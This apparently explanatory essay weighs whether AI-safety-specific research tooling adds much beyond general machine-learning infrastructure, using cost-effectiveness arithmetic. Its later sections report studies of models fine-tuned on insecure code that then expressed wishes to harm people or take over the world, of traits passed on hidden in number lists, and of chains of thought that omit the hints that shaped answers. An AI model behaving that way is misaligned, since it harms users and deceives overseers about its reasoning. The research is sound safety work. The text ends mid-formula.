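# Does safety-specific tooling add much when general machine-learning infrastructure exists anyway?

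## The dispute and the tools it concerns

AI safety research studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of the work is experimental, so researchers need software to run models, look inside them, retrain them and test how they behave. Much of what they use is general infrastructure, meaning software, models and services that companies, universities and volunteers built for machine learning as a whole. They also use safety-specific tooling, meaning software, models or datasets built mainly for AI safety research, whoever paid for them. Building safety-specific tools takes engineers and grant money that could go elsewhere, and whether the tools are worth it depends on how far researchers could get without them.

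### One experiment, written twice

A language model turns text into numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers, called activations, from the ones before. A researcher who suspects that a few activations carry a particular meaning can overwrite them partway through a run and look at what the model then writes. PyTorch, a general library for building and running neural networks, already supports this through hooks, which are functions that a researcher attaches to part of a model to read or change its activations as it runs.

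In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give code for the same experiment in plain PyTorch and in NNsight, a library they wrote for such work. The experiment runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10 at the prompt's last position. This reverses the meaning of the output, for instance from "truth" to "lie". The code takes three lines in NNsight and six in PyTorch, which needs two lines to define a function that sets the neurons and one each to attach the function, prepare the prompt, run the model and remove the function.

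Three lines is a small saving, but the longer version causes more trouble when something goes wrong. Neel Nanda, who wrote the TransformerLens library for reverse-engineering language models, warns in its *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* that hooks stay on the model until something removes them. If the run crashes before the sixth line, the next experiment may run on an altered model without any warning. Nanda's library removes the hooks at the end of each run, though he admits that an error inside a hook can prevent this. PyTorch hooks also act on the input or output of a whole layer, so a researcher may have to rewrite a layer's code to reach a number in the middle of it.

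Models also use different names for the same parts. GPT-2 keeps its layers under `transformer.h` and LLaMA keeps them under `model.layers`, so a hook written for one fails on the other. Clément Dumas created nnterp, a wrapper around NNsight, to give such models a common set of names. Specialised libraries can add to the confusion because, according to *Penzai + Treescope* (2024), which presents another toolkit of this kind, a researcher has to learn each library's conventions as well as each model's.

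None of this stops a competent programmer, but it sometimes takes an afternoon to work around or causes a silent bug. A good part of the dispute is about how much these delays and bugs matter.

### What the general infrastructure provides

The lowest layer is the computation library, usually PyTorch, with Google's JAX as an alternative. It handles the arithmetic, the training and the hooks. Specialised tools depend on it too. *TDHook* (2025) describes an interpretability library built around PyTorch's own hooks. Its developers used Hugging Face's transformers package to load language models, and scikit-learn, a standard statistics package, to train linear probes (simple classifiers that test whether activations contain particular information).

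The next layer up is the model library and its hub. Hugging Face maintains code for many model designs and hosts the accompanying files, so a researcher can load a model and its text converter with two calls. These files include open weights, which are model parameters that their owners publish so that anyone can download and run the model. Without open weights, nobody outside the company that developed a model could do the experiment above. No library removes this restriction for closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name it as a key limitation of their own system.

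Fine-tuning and inference services manage the hardware for their users. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data, and a safety researcher can use it to make a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a particular failure so that others can study it. Inference services run a model on someone else's machines and return its answers, which is often enough for studying behaviour. It was not enough for studying internals, at least in 2024, when Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues reviewed the main systems for serving models to many users at once (vLLM, Hugging Face's TGI and Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM) and found that all of them gave only black-box access, in which users send text and receive text but cannot see inside the model. Researchers who wanted activations had to host the model themselves, which for a model of 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of GPU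 memory spread over several machines.

Evaluation platforms are at the top. An evaluation framework is software that runs a model on a set of tasks, records what it does and scores the result. When the model can execute code or browse files, the tests also need a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where its actions can't affect real systems. Companies that build products on language models need much of the same tooling to check whether a new version answers customers worse than the old one, and vendors sell it to them. A safety researcher can use the same tools to test for deception or dangerous knowledge by writing different tasks.

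General machine-learning infrastructure works well for safety research wherever the work resembles ordinary machine learning, such as loading, training, running and scoring models. It offers less to researchers who want to examine the internals of a very large model that someone else is running.

### Three ways to sort a tool

Besides code, safety-specific tooling includes model organisms published for others to study and published sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features, each of which may be interpretable. These have few commercial users so far and are easy to classify as safety-specific. Most software is harder to classify, and the answer depends on whether one considers why it was built, who paid for it, or what it does.

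Developers' stated motives do not clearly separate safety tools from general ones. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) presented a library from Facebook AI that traces a model's prediction back to the inputs, neurons and layers responsible for it. They advertise that it handles images, text, audio and video, that others can extend it, and that it is easy to use, but they give no safety motive. In *pyvene*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) at Stanford presented a library for interventions on activations and listed four areas that need them: editing, steering, robustness and interpretability. A safety researcher and a product engineer could both find their own work on that list. People in the field tend to treat TransformerLens as the prime example of a safety tool, but Nanda's stated reasons for it are scientific: nobody knows how language models work, this offends him,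 and he could not find decent open-source tools for finding out.

Sorting tools by funder works worse, although it looks more objective, because the same code can be funded as both public science and AI safety philanthropy. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), the shared service on which NNsight experiments can run. In the announcement, NSF spoke of learning how large language models operate and of AI's long-term effects on society. The NNsight team's acknowledgements list NSF alongside Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a large AI safety programme that supported six team members, and Manifund, a platform for small grants that supported a seventh.

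Classifying tools by function puts Captum, pyvene, NNsight and TransformerLens together, because all four show or change what happens inside a network. Function is closer to what a researcher cares about when choosing a tool, but using it alone would make PyTorch's hooks a safety tool too.

Institutions do not settle the matter either:

- EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released Pythia, a suite of open-weight models for analysing how language models change over training and with size. Safety researchers use it heavily, and so do people with no interest in safety.
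- University laboratories, such as those behind pyvene and NNsight, publish for whoever wants to study models, and take money from both kinds of funder.
- The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, built the evaluation framework Inspect to test models for dangerous abilities, but the software will run any test one gives it.
- Anthropic's interpretability team built Garçon, a system for inspecting large models on a remote cluster. The team does safety research, a company that sells models pays for it, and outsiders cannot use the result.

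The definition at the start of this section classifies a tool by the use its builders mainly had in mind, regardless of who funded it. TransformerLens and Inspect therefore count as safety-specific, and Captum counts as general. TransformerLens is in the first group because safety researchers make up so much of its intended audience. Reasonable people could classify pyvene and NNsight either way.

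How much safety-specific tooling appears to add depends on whether pyvene, NNsight and Captum count as general infrastructure. If they do, general infrastructure already does a good deal of interpretability, which leaves little for a dedicated tool to add. If they don't, the general layers provide only bare hooks, and the same dedicated tool appears to add a lot. Someone's claim that safety tooling adds much or little may therefore reflect only how they classified these tools.

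### The case that general tools are enough

Both sides are arguing about a tool's counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happens with the tool and what would have happened without it. Estimating that value requires assuming a baseline, meaning what would happen if nobody built the tool. The sceptics assume a baseline in which researchers would still have plenty of general machine-learning infrastructure.

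Their argument begins with substitutes, other tools that would let researchers do the same work with equal or greater effort. On a researcher's own hardware, plain PyTorch is nearly always a substitute for an interpretability library. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say that NNsight can express any experiment that PyTorch hooks can. For a model that fits on a local machine, PyTorch can also express nearly any NNsight experiment, since NNsight runs PyTorch code. The library makes these experiments shorter and safer to write, but researchers could run them without it.

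Between 2022 and 2024 researchers also released five similar libraries, TransformerLens, baukit, pyvene, NNsight and Penzai, all of which let users read and change activations. If any one of them had never appeared, its users could have switched to another. This is good evidence that someone will build a tool when enough people want it, though it is weaker evidence than five independent efforts would be, because the later teams knew the earlier libraries and could learn from them. It also doesn't show how long users would have had to wait for the first one.

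The sceptic also appeals to markets. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn argues that commercial and safety incentives now align for some kinds of safety tool. He expects companies to deploy hundreds of billions of AI agents and to pay for tools that monitor them, attack them in tests and explain their failures. He compares the likely market to IT security, which he puts at 5 to 10% of the IT market. Goodfire already sells interpretability tools, and Irregular works on security evaluations. Hobbhahn says for-profit companies could also have built Inspect and Docent (a tool for examining what agents did), which non-profit bodies built. *AI safety needs startups*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that research may drift from what the field needs if it never has to attract buyers.

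If that is right, a grant for such a tool may do little more than change who builds it. The grant may even cause crowding out, where one builder's or funder's project deters another from similar work. A start-up will hesitate to sell what a charity gives away, and an AI company that would have paid for a monitoring tool can take the free one and spend the money on something else.

This strong version of the position is a reconstruction, and Hobbhahn does not hold it. He wants people who care about safety to found the companies, and he has a stake in the question because his organisation, Apollo Research, is building products to observe and control coding agents. He also says only that companies *could* build a tool like Inspect. The sceptic's argument requires them to have built one at about the same time, in a form that safety researchers could afford and modify.

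### The case that dedicated tools add a lot

Nanda makes the case for this side most clearly. He left Anthropic's interpretability team to do independent research, and in explaining why he wrote TransformerLens, he says he was "extremely frustrated" by the tools he found. He writes that there was excellent infrastructure for using and training models, such as Hugging Face and DeepSpeed, but very little for investigating how they work. This seems to be because many people pay to use and train models, while in 2022 hardly anybody paid to study their internals. NSF made a similar claim about large models when it funded NDIF, saying that the ability to see a model's internal computations on a platform like NDIF was "currently unavailable in academia".

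The best numbers come from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the NNsight team, who recorded the largest open-weight model studied in each of 184 interpretability papers. They graded the models by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. In 60.6% of the papers since February 2023, the largest model scored below 40%, although much better open models were available by then. The team concludes that a lack of capable models cannot be the whole reason and that engineering barriers may be part of it.

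That may be so, but the survey shows only that researchers stayed with weak models, not how many of them wanted to. A small model is often the right choice because it is cheap and there is less of it to understand. Nanda himself tells newcomers that many important open problems need only a small model and a free notebook in the browser. The team was also introducing a product meant to close the gap it had measured.

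The other half of the case for safety-specific tooling is that it reduces friction in research. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for work in AI safety, tells software engineers that safety researchers spend significant time on infrastructure problems, such as evaluation runs that partly fail overnight, requests to a model that time out, and samples that somebody has to restart. Each problem is trivial by itself, but exploratory research consists of many quick attempts, most of which lead nowhere. A researcher who needs a day to set up each attempt will make fewer of them and drop the unusual ones first. Nanda therefore designed his library to keep the time between having an idea and seeing a result as short as possible. There is no measurement of how much this friction matters. Researchers don't publish the projects they abandoned because their tools wouldn't work, so this part of the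 argument rests on the testimony of people who felt the friction and then built tools to reduce it.

Hobbhahn also concedes to this side that many parts of safety research would gain nothing from having to turn a profit, and that a company can get "pulled sideways" towards whatever is currently selling.

The two sides would probably argue longest about Garçon. By 2021, a company had built this good tool for looking inside large models without any charity asking it to, as the sceptic predicts, but it kept the tool in-house. Independent researchers had nothing like it until Nanda left the company and wrote his own version, TransformerLens, with Garçon's interface as his main inspiration. Whether TransformerLens added much therefore depends on how long those researchers would otherwise have waited for a similar tool, and on what they would have managed with plain hooks in the meantime.

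## Defining what would have happened without the tool

Nobody can observe how long researchers would have waited for a comparable library if Nanda had not written TransformerLens, but we can estimate the wait step by step. Two people who disagree about a tool can then at least find the number they disagree about.

1. Name the users and the work they do. "The interpretability community" is too vague to check. "Sixty people who edit activations in models that fit on one GPU" is narrow enough that someone could ask a few of them what they use now.
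2. List the substitutes. Users can always carry on as they are, so this list is never empty. They might also extend an existing library, pay a vendor, wait for another group's release or write private scripts, which coding agents have made cheaper.
3. Estimate when each substitute would arrive and how much of the work it would do.
4. Count only the difference between what users achieve with the tool and what they would have achieved with the best substitute available at the time.

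Estimating when a substitute would have arrived takes the most guesswork, and the dates of later tools are a poor guide. The pyvene and NNsight papers appeared about two years after TransformerLens. Without Nanda's example, those teams might have needed longer. But TransformerLens also satisfied many of the people who wanted such a library, so without it somebody might have built an alternative sooner.

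### Hours, projects, dates and errors

A tool can help research by saving hours, making projects possible, producing results sooner or preventing errors. Each benefit needs a separate estimate because a substitute may provide some of them and not others.

People do more of a task once it gets quicker, which makes the hours a tool saves harder to count. Suppose a researcher used to run 8 experiments a year at 10 hours of setup each, and with a new tool runs 20 at 2 hours each. Multiplying the 8 hours saved per experiment by 20 gives 160 hours, which is too high because the researcher evidently didn't think the 12 extra experiments were worth 10 hours each. The tool saves 64 hours on the original 8 experiments. Each extra experiment gains the researcher between 0 and 8 hours, and using the midpoint of 4 adds 48 hours, for a total of 112.

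Some projects would not happen without the tool. A student with only a laptop cannot study the activations of a very large model, but a shared service such as NDIF can make that study possible. The gain is the value of the study minus the value of whatever the student would have done instead, which might have been a good study of a smaller model.

In other cases somebody would have obtained the same result later, and the tool's contribution is having it months earlier. That matters a great deal if a company makes a deployment decision during those months, or if other researchers build on the result, but very little if nobody uses the result until after it would have appeared anyway.

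Errors are the hardest to count. When a leftover hook corrupts the next experiment and nobody notices, the main harm may be the months other people spend on a false finding. An estimate needs the number of runs, the chance of a bug in each, the chance that nobody catches it, and the resulting harm. A shared library also adds a risk, because one bug in it reaches every user.

The four gains overlap. If a researcher spends 80 saved hours on a new study, an evaluator can count the hours or the study, but not both.

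### A worked example

Every number in this example is invented. A funder spends $400,000 on a tool that saves each of 60 users 80 hours a year, compared with how they work now. The tool stays useful for three years. It therefore saves 60 × 80 × 3 = 14,400 hours, at a cost of about $28 per hour saved.

Suppose there is a probability of 0.6 that another group would have released an equally good tool nine months later. In that case the funder's tool makes a difference for only nine months and saves 3,600 hours. With probability 0.4 nobody else would have built one, and all 14,400 hours count. The expected gain is 0.6 × 3,600 + 0.4 × 14,400 = 7,920 hours, and the cost per hour rises to about $51. (Averaging the costs per hour in the two cases, $111 and $28, would give $78. That is the wrong figure for a funder who makes many such grants, whose total spending divided by total hours will tend towards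 $51.)

If p is the probability of a substitute and d is its delay in years, the expected gain in hours is

4,800 × [3 − p × (3 − d)].

The table gives the expected hours and the cost of each hour for other values.

| Probability of an equal substitute | Arrives after 3 months | Arrives after 9 months | Arrives after 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10,440 hours, $38 | 11,160 hours, $36 | 12,240 hours, $33 |
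| 0.6 | 6,480 hours, $62 | 7,920 hours, $51 | 10,080 hours, $40 |
| 0.9 | 2,520 hours, $159 | 4,680 hours, $85 | 7,920 hours, $51 |

The delay before a substitute appears hardly matters when a substitute is unlikely, but it matters a lot when one is nearly certain. At a probability of 0.9, an hour costs three times as much if the wait is three months rather than eighteen. Two people can agree about a tool's value while disagreeing about how the field would have developed without it. If one thinks a substitute was likely within nine months and the other thinks it was almost certain within eighteen, both would arrive at $51.

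The formula assumes that the substitute is as good as the funder's tool. If the substitute saved only 70% as many hours, 30% of the tool's savings would still count as a gain after the substitute arrived. The expected gain would then be 9,864 hours, at a cost of about $41 per hour.

The calculation also assumes that all 60 users start on the first day. Suppose the tool has 20 users in its first year, 60 in its second and 100 in its third, which still saves 14,400 hours in total. A substitute that started nine months later and grew at the same pace would save 8,400 hours by the end of the third year, putting the funder's tool ahead by 6,000 hours rather than 3,600. The gap is larger because the substitute would not yet have reached its nine months of highest use.

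### When another builder would have done it

The argument that somebody else would have done the work anyway is called replaceability, and it comes up most often in careers advice. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, used to illustrate it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have taken the job, so the first surgeon's true impact is smaller than 100 lives. The organisation had sometimes suggested that the true impact of a job is typically near zero, but it retracted this and apologised in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The argument shows that the impact is smaller than it looks, but not by how much, so the remaining impact may still be large.

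80,000 Hours gave three reasons why people overestimate how replaceable a worker is, and each also applies to tools. First, an employer may not find anyone else to hire. Similarly, there may be no other team that can write fast GPU code and also knows what interpretability researchers want. Second, the person hired is probably better at the job than the runner-up, and similarly a substitute tool may well be worse. Third, the runner-up does something else of value, as would a team that dropped its plans for a similar tool.

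The value of that last effect depends on who the other team is. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that someone who takes a job an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly be advancing that other person's priorities. A safety non-profit that drops its plans for a tool will probably do other safety work, while a company that sells evaluation software will have its engineers build whatever its customers want next.

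The same is true of money. In the worked example, suppose the other group would have spent $400,000 on its tool, but now gives up the idea and spends the money on something that saves one research hour per $100, or 4,000 hours in total. This happens with probability 0.6, so it adds 2,400 expected hours to the 7,920, and the funder's cost per hour falls to about $39. Crowding out is therefore better in this example than duplication, where both groups build the same tool and no money is freed.

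GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, makes this kind of calculation for real grants. Its paper *The fungibility question* (2024) describes a programme that gives children seasonal drugs against malaria. GiveWell estimates a 20% chance that one of the two largest malaria funders would pay for the programme in Sokoto State, Nigeria, if GiveWell didn't, and a 65% chance in Togo. It estimates that, compared with handing out the same money in cash, the programme does about 30 times as much good in Sokoto and about 11 times as much in Togo.

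Only part of that gap comes from crowding out. GiveWell's staff treat money displaced from the Global Fund, one of the two funders, as about 14% as valuable as the malaria programme. On a simple calculation, the programme keeps 83% of its value after crowding out in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. That difference alone would reduce 30 to about 16, so the rest of the drop to 11 must come from other differences between the two places.

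A reader asked where the 20% and 65% came from, and a staff member replied that they were "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell can check such guesses by looking back at programmes it declined to fund and seeing how many went ahead without it. A funder of research tools could do the same with its rejected applications. If most of the rejected tools appeared within a year anyway, from the same team or another, the funder should assume a high probability of substitutes for the tools it accepts.

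Funders can also overestimate how much outside money they have attracted. GiveWell (2011) warned that the more outside money a donor claims to have drawn in, the more likely it is that the other party is drawing in the donor's money instead. If a foundation gives $50,000 towards a tool on which a company spends $1 million, the company probably wanted the tool anyway.

### Counting the builders' time once

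People who build tools could have done research instead. That loss counts against the tool, but it is easy to count it twice, once as the builders' salaries and again as lost research.

GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) has an example with the same structure. A charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which causes a government to spend $5,000 distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its money. Counting everybody's spending as a cost gives $10,000 for 1,000 lives, or $10 a life. Counting only the charity's $5,000 and subtracting the 250 lives gives about $6.67 a life. GiveWell moved from the first method to the second. Counting the full $10,000 and also subtracting the 250 lives would give $13.33 a life, but that counts the government's money twice, once as spending and once as the lives it would otherwise have saved.

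In the worked example, suppose that $300,000 of the $400,000 pays for 4,000 hours of the builders' time, at $75 an hour, and that they would otherwise have spent those hours on research as useful as their users'. If the salaries count as a cost, the tool provides 7,920 hours for $400,000, or about $51 each. Subtracting the builders' lost research hours from the gain instead leaves a net 3,920 hours for the remaining $100,000, or about $26 each. Both figures support the grant because they are below $75, the price of hiring a researcher for an hour. Counting both the salaries and the lost research gives $102 an hour, which would lead the funder to wrongly reject the tool.

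Salaries can understate what the builders gave up to make the tool. An outstanding researcher's other work might have been worth far more than their salary. If so, only the difference is an additional cost, because the budget already includes the salary.

### Dividing credit between builders

Many tools are useful only in combination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Ana writes a library for editing activations and Ben sets up a service that runs large models for it. Together they save researchers 10,000 hours, but neither tool is useful alone, so Ana and Ben each get counterfactual credit for the full 10,000 hours. A funder who supported both and added up their reports would claim 20,000 hours.

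Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the total so that the shares add up to it. To find one person's share, one takes every order in which the contributors could have joined, works out how much that person adds on joining in each, and averages the results. With two people there are two orders, so Ana's share is

½ × v(Ana) + ½ × [v(Ana and Ben) − v(Ben)],

where v stands for the hours that the people in brackets save between them. Here that is ½ × 0 + ½ × (10,000 − 0) = 5,000 hours, and Ben gets the same. If Ana's library could save 4,000 hours without Ben's service, her share would rise to 7,000 and his would fall to 3,000.

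The two kinds of credit also differ when tools are substitutes. If Ana and Ben write interchangeable libraries, and either one alone would save the 10,000 hours, each has a counterfactual credit of zero. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at about the same time. The world would still have had calculus if only one of them had invented it, so neither gets any counterfactual credit, but each gets half the credit under Shapley values.

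Sempere also wants people to choose projects by Shapley value, because people who each pursue the most counterfactual credit can do worse as a group. Suppose Ana and Ben could each save 6,000 hours by working alone. If each expects the other to join the shared project, each gets counterfactual credit for all 10,000 hours it would save, so both join. They save 10,000 hours together, when separately they would have saved 12,000. If they had used Shapley values, each would have counted only 5,000 hours for the shared project and chosen to work alone.

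This advice fails once one of them has committed. If Ben has built the service and cannot get his time back, Ana can save 10,000 hours by writing the library or 6,000 by working alone. She should write the library, but she would work alone if she went by her Shapley share, which is only 5,000. Shapley values therefore suit funders who are planning together, or who want to add up their claims afterwards without double counting. For a single decision, where other people's choices are already made or predictable, the counterfactual difference is the better guide.

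Shapley shares also depend on who counts as a contributor. Ana's library needs PyTorch, open weights and Hugging Face's model code as well as Ben's service. If all five contributors are counted as indispensable, her share falls to 2,000 hours, although her work is the same. In Sempere's example of a charity that sends vaccination reminders in an Indian state, treating the government as ten separate agencies raises the charity's cost per vaccination from $0.40 to $2.20. Someone deciding whether to fund Ana can avoid this by putting PyTorch and the rest in the baseline, since they will exist whatever she does.

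### Does public research money displace private money?

All these calculations need a probability that others would have paid, which nobody seems to have measured for safety tools. The nearest large body of evidence comes from economists, who have long studied whether firms cut their own spending on research and development (R&D) when governments provide funding.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies. In 11 of 33 sets of results, public money replaced private money on balance. This was much more common in studies of firms and smaller units (9 of 19) than of industries and whole countries (2 of 14).

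The industry and country results may overstate how much public money adds to private research. A promising technology attracts both public and private money, so the two can rise together even if neither causes the other. Public money can also push up wages. David and colleagues cite Austan Goolsbee, who found that US government spending on R&D raised the average pay of scientists and engineers. A firm may then spend more without doing more research. Something similar could happen in safety tooling if several funders compete for the same few engineers.

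David and colleagues doubted that a single right answer exists, because the programmes differed so much. They also complained that most researchers never specified which policy change they were comparing with what. People who argue about a safety tool without stating a baseline make the same mistake.

They also describe how displacement can happen. Agencies want a high success rate, so they tend to pick projects that promise good private returns, and firms would have paid for many of those themselves. Funders of tools face the same temptation, because a tool with hundreds of eager users is a safe grant but also the kind a company is most likely to build.

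Later researchers pooled the estimates from many studies, and they found less displacement:

- Correa, Andres and Borja-Vega, in *The impact of government support on firm R&D investments*, combined 37 studies published between 2004 and 2011. They concluded that subsidies do not crowd out firms' own spending but add to it.
- Dimos and Pugh (2016), in *The effectiveness of R&D subsidies*, corrected for the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results. They too rejected crowding out, but they found no substantial extra spending either.
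- Dimos, Pugh and colleagues (2022), in *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies*, estimated that an extra dollar of public support leads firms to add about 7.5 cents of their own. Of the 347 estimates for subsidies that they collected, 8.4% showed crowding out.

That 8.4% covers only cases where firms cut their own spending. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* reports that about 40 to 45% of estimates show either crowding out or no additional spending. Fornaro (2026) reviews roughly the last 20 years of studies in *The impact of R&D policies* and concludes that public support stimulates private R&D, though he stresses that context and policy design are crucial. The average effect therefore seems to be slightly positive, with a lot of variation around it.

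The effect of funding varies partly with the size of the recipient. Bajgar and Srholec (2025), in *Crowding in or crowding out?*, compared firms whose proposals scored just above the funding cutoff of a Czech subsidy programme with firms that scored just below it. Among small and medium-sized firms, each unit of subsidy was associated with about 2.5 units of additional R&D spending. They found no evidence of a positive effect among large firms. The difference appeared to arise because small firms had more trouble financing projects themselves. By analogy, a grant to a small non-profit with no other income probably changes more than one to an AI company that could pay for the tool itself.

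None of these averages can be used as p in the worked example. Most of the studies measure what a firm does with its own budget after it receives public money, whereas a funder of tools needs to know what other builders would have done. A 2025 study by Akerman and colleagues, summarised by Fornaro, is a closer parallel. It looks at the public agricultural research centres that Brazil set up from the 1970s. The centres produced additional research on the country's own soils and crops without crowding out other institutions' work, and farm productivity rose most in the municipalities whose ecology was closest to what the centres studied. This suggests that displacement is less likely when a funder supports work that existing institutions have neglected, though one case from farming proves little about software.

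## Safety studies done with general tools alone

Several influential studies suggest that safety researchers can do a lot with a fine-tuning service, a model with open weights and a list of questions. Replications are the best evidence for this, because the original researchers may have used a safety library without needing it. If another team gets the same result with ordinary tools, the library wasn't essential.

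### Training a model on insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, in which training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws. Some of the models' answers to questions unrelated to code then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. It did not appear when the code was secure or when the data presented insecure code as teaching material.

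The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on eight questions that the original team picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions the team had registered in advance.

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and their open models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each of the model's weight matrices W₀ as it is, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product:

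W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA.

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their product. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 32 adjusts about 262,000. This greatly affects who can afford the experiment. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes LoRA training of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on a single GPU, and full fine-tuning on eight H100s coordinated by Hugging Face's Accelerate library.

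Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the training with commercial services in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned two GPT models through OpenAI and two Qwen models through Tinker, a service for training open-weight models. They asked each model the original eight questions, 30 times per question, and GPT-4o scored how aligned each answer was, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
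|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Training on secure code did not harm the GPT models, so fine-tuning alone does not explain their results. The Qwen models got worse even after training on secure code, and Qwen3's coherence score fell from 98.8 to 45.6, so the fine-tuning itself seems to have caused part of their decline.

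Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tested, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1 showed it in both training runs. Costa and Vicente had to drop DeepSeek-V3.1 because it answered most questions with code, and GPT-4o could score only 18 of the 240 answers from the version trained on insecure code. The two teams used very different methods. Costa and Vicente updated the model after every 4 examples, or about 1,500 times, while Schreiber and Goldstein updated it after every 128, or 43 times, and asked for sentence completions rather than answers to questions. A better library probably wouldn't have prevented this discrepancy, because it arose from choices that researchers have to make with any software.

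Studying emergent misalignment therefore required no safety-specific software. But safety-specific tooling also includes datasets, and Costa and Vicente trained on the code examples that Betley and colleagues had published. The dataset was essential to their study, or at least saved them from making another.

### Numbers that carry a preference

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

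1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. Discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student sometimes names the cat much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found this reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's service, and less reliably in open models.

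Nief and colleagues reproduced Cloud and colleagues' subliminal learning result with general software. They generated 10,000 examples per dataset with vLLM and fine-tuned the student with PEFT, Hugging Face's library for LoRA and similar methods. The result depended on the LoRA rank. At rank 8, which Cloud and colleagues had used for their open models, a preference for cats transmits well but one for eagles only weakly. The eagle preference transmits best at rank 64, and the effect disappears with full fine-tuning.

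The wording of the prompt mattered even more. An untrained student named the wolf 8.9% of the time. A student trained at rank 8 with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT named the wolf 97.9% of the time under the same prompt, but 0.9% of the time under a prompt that called it Qwen.

To locate the preference, Nief and colleagues switched LoRA's changes on and off at individual words. When they trained with the Qwen prompt, keeping the changes only at the word "Qwen" preserved most of the effect. They adapted this technique from their own earlier work and combined it with activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another. A dedicated library might have made this analysis more convenient, but the basic finding required neither a library nor a large model. *Liminal Training* describes the same phenomenon in Qwen models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, which pick up the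 trait within the first 10 to 20 training steps.

### Whether stated reasoning is faithful

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. Turpin and colleagues studied faithfulness in 2023, and most of the work since then has required only sending text to a model and reading the text it returns.

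*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) has a typical design. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer. They then repeat the question, but first add "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" and a different option chosen at random. They keep the cases where the model switches to the professor's option and examine whether its reasoning is faithful, for instance by checking whether it mentions the hint. The study used three public question sets and three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, all general resources.

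*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews similar experiments on larger models. One found that the reasoning models QwQ-32B, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one kind of hint. In another, Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

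Lanham and colleagues altered Claude models' reasoning by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, to see whether the models then answered differently. This requires a model that will continue from text the researcher has edited. Open weights always allow that, but a company's service may not.

These studies use no safety-specific software. The main dispute is about how to interpret their results. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that reasoning can be faithful even when it never mentions the hint. Software can count how often the hint is mentioned, but researchers still have to decide whether leaving it out makes the reasoning unfaithful.

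### Averages of activations

Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, do require access to a model's internals. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers start from a plain description of a trait, collect activations with and without it, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it).

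They can then monitor how strongly v appears as the model runs, or add α × v to the activations, using a negative α to suppress the trait. A PyTorch hook can read the activations and add the vector, so no safety-specific component appears essential, although a library that manages the hooks would be convenient. This conclusion is based on the simplicity of the arithmetic, so it is weaker than the conclusions based on replications.

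Costa and Vicente took a related measurement on a much larger model. They gave Qwen3-235B 1,000 different personas to play and recorded 4,096 activations after each of its 94 layers. To see how varied the personas were inside the model, they calculated the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

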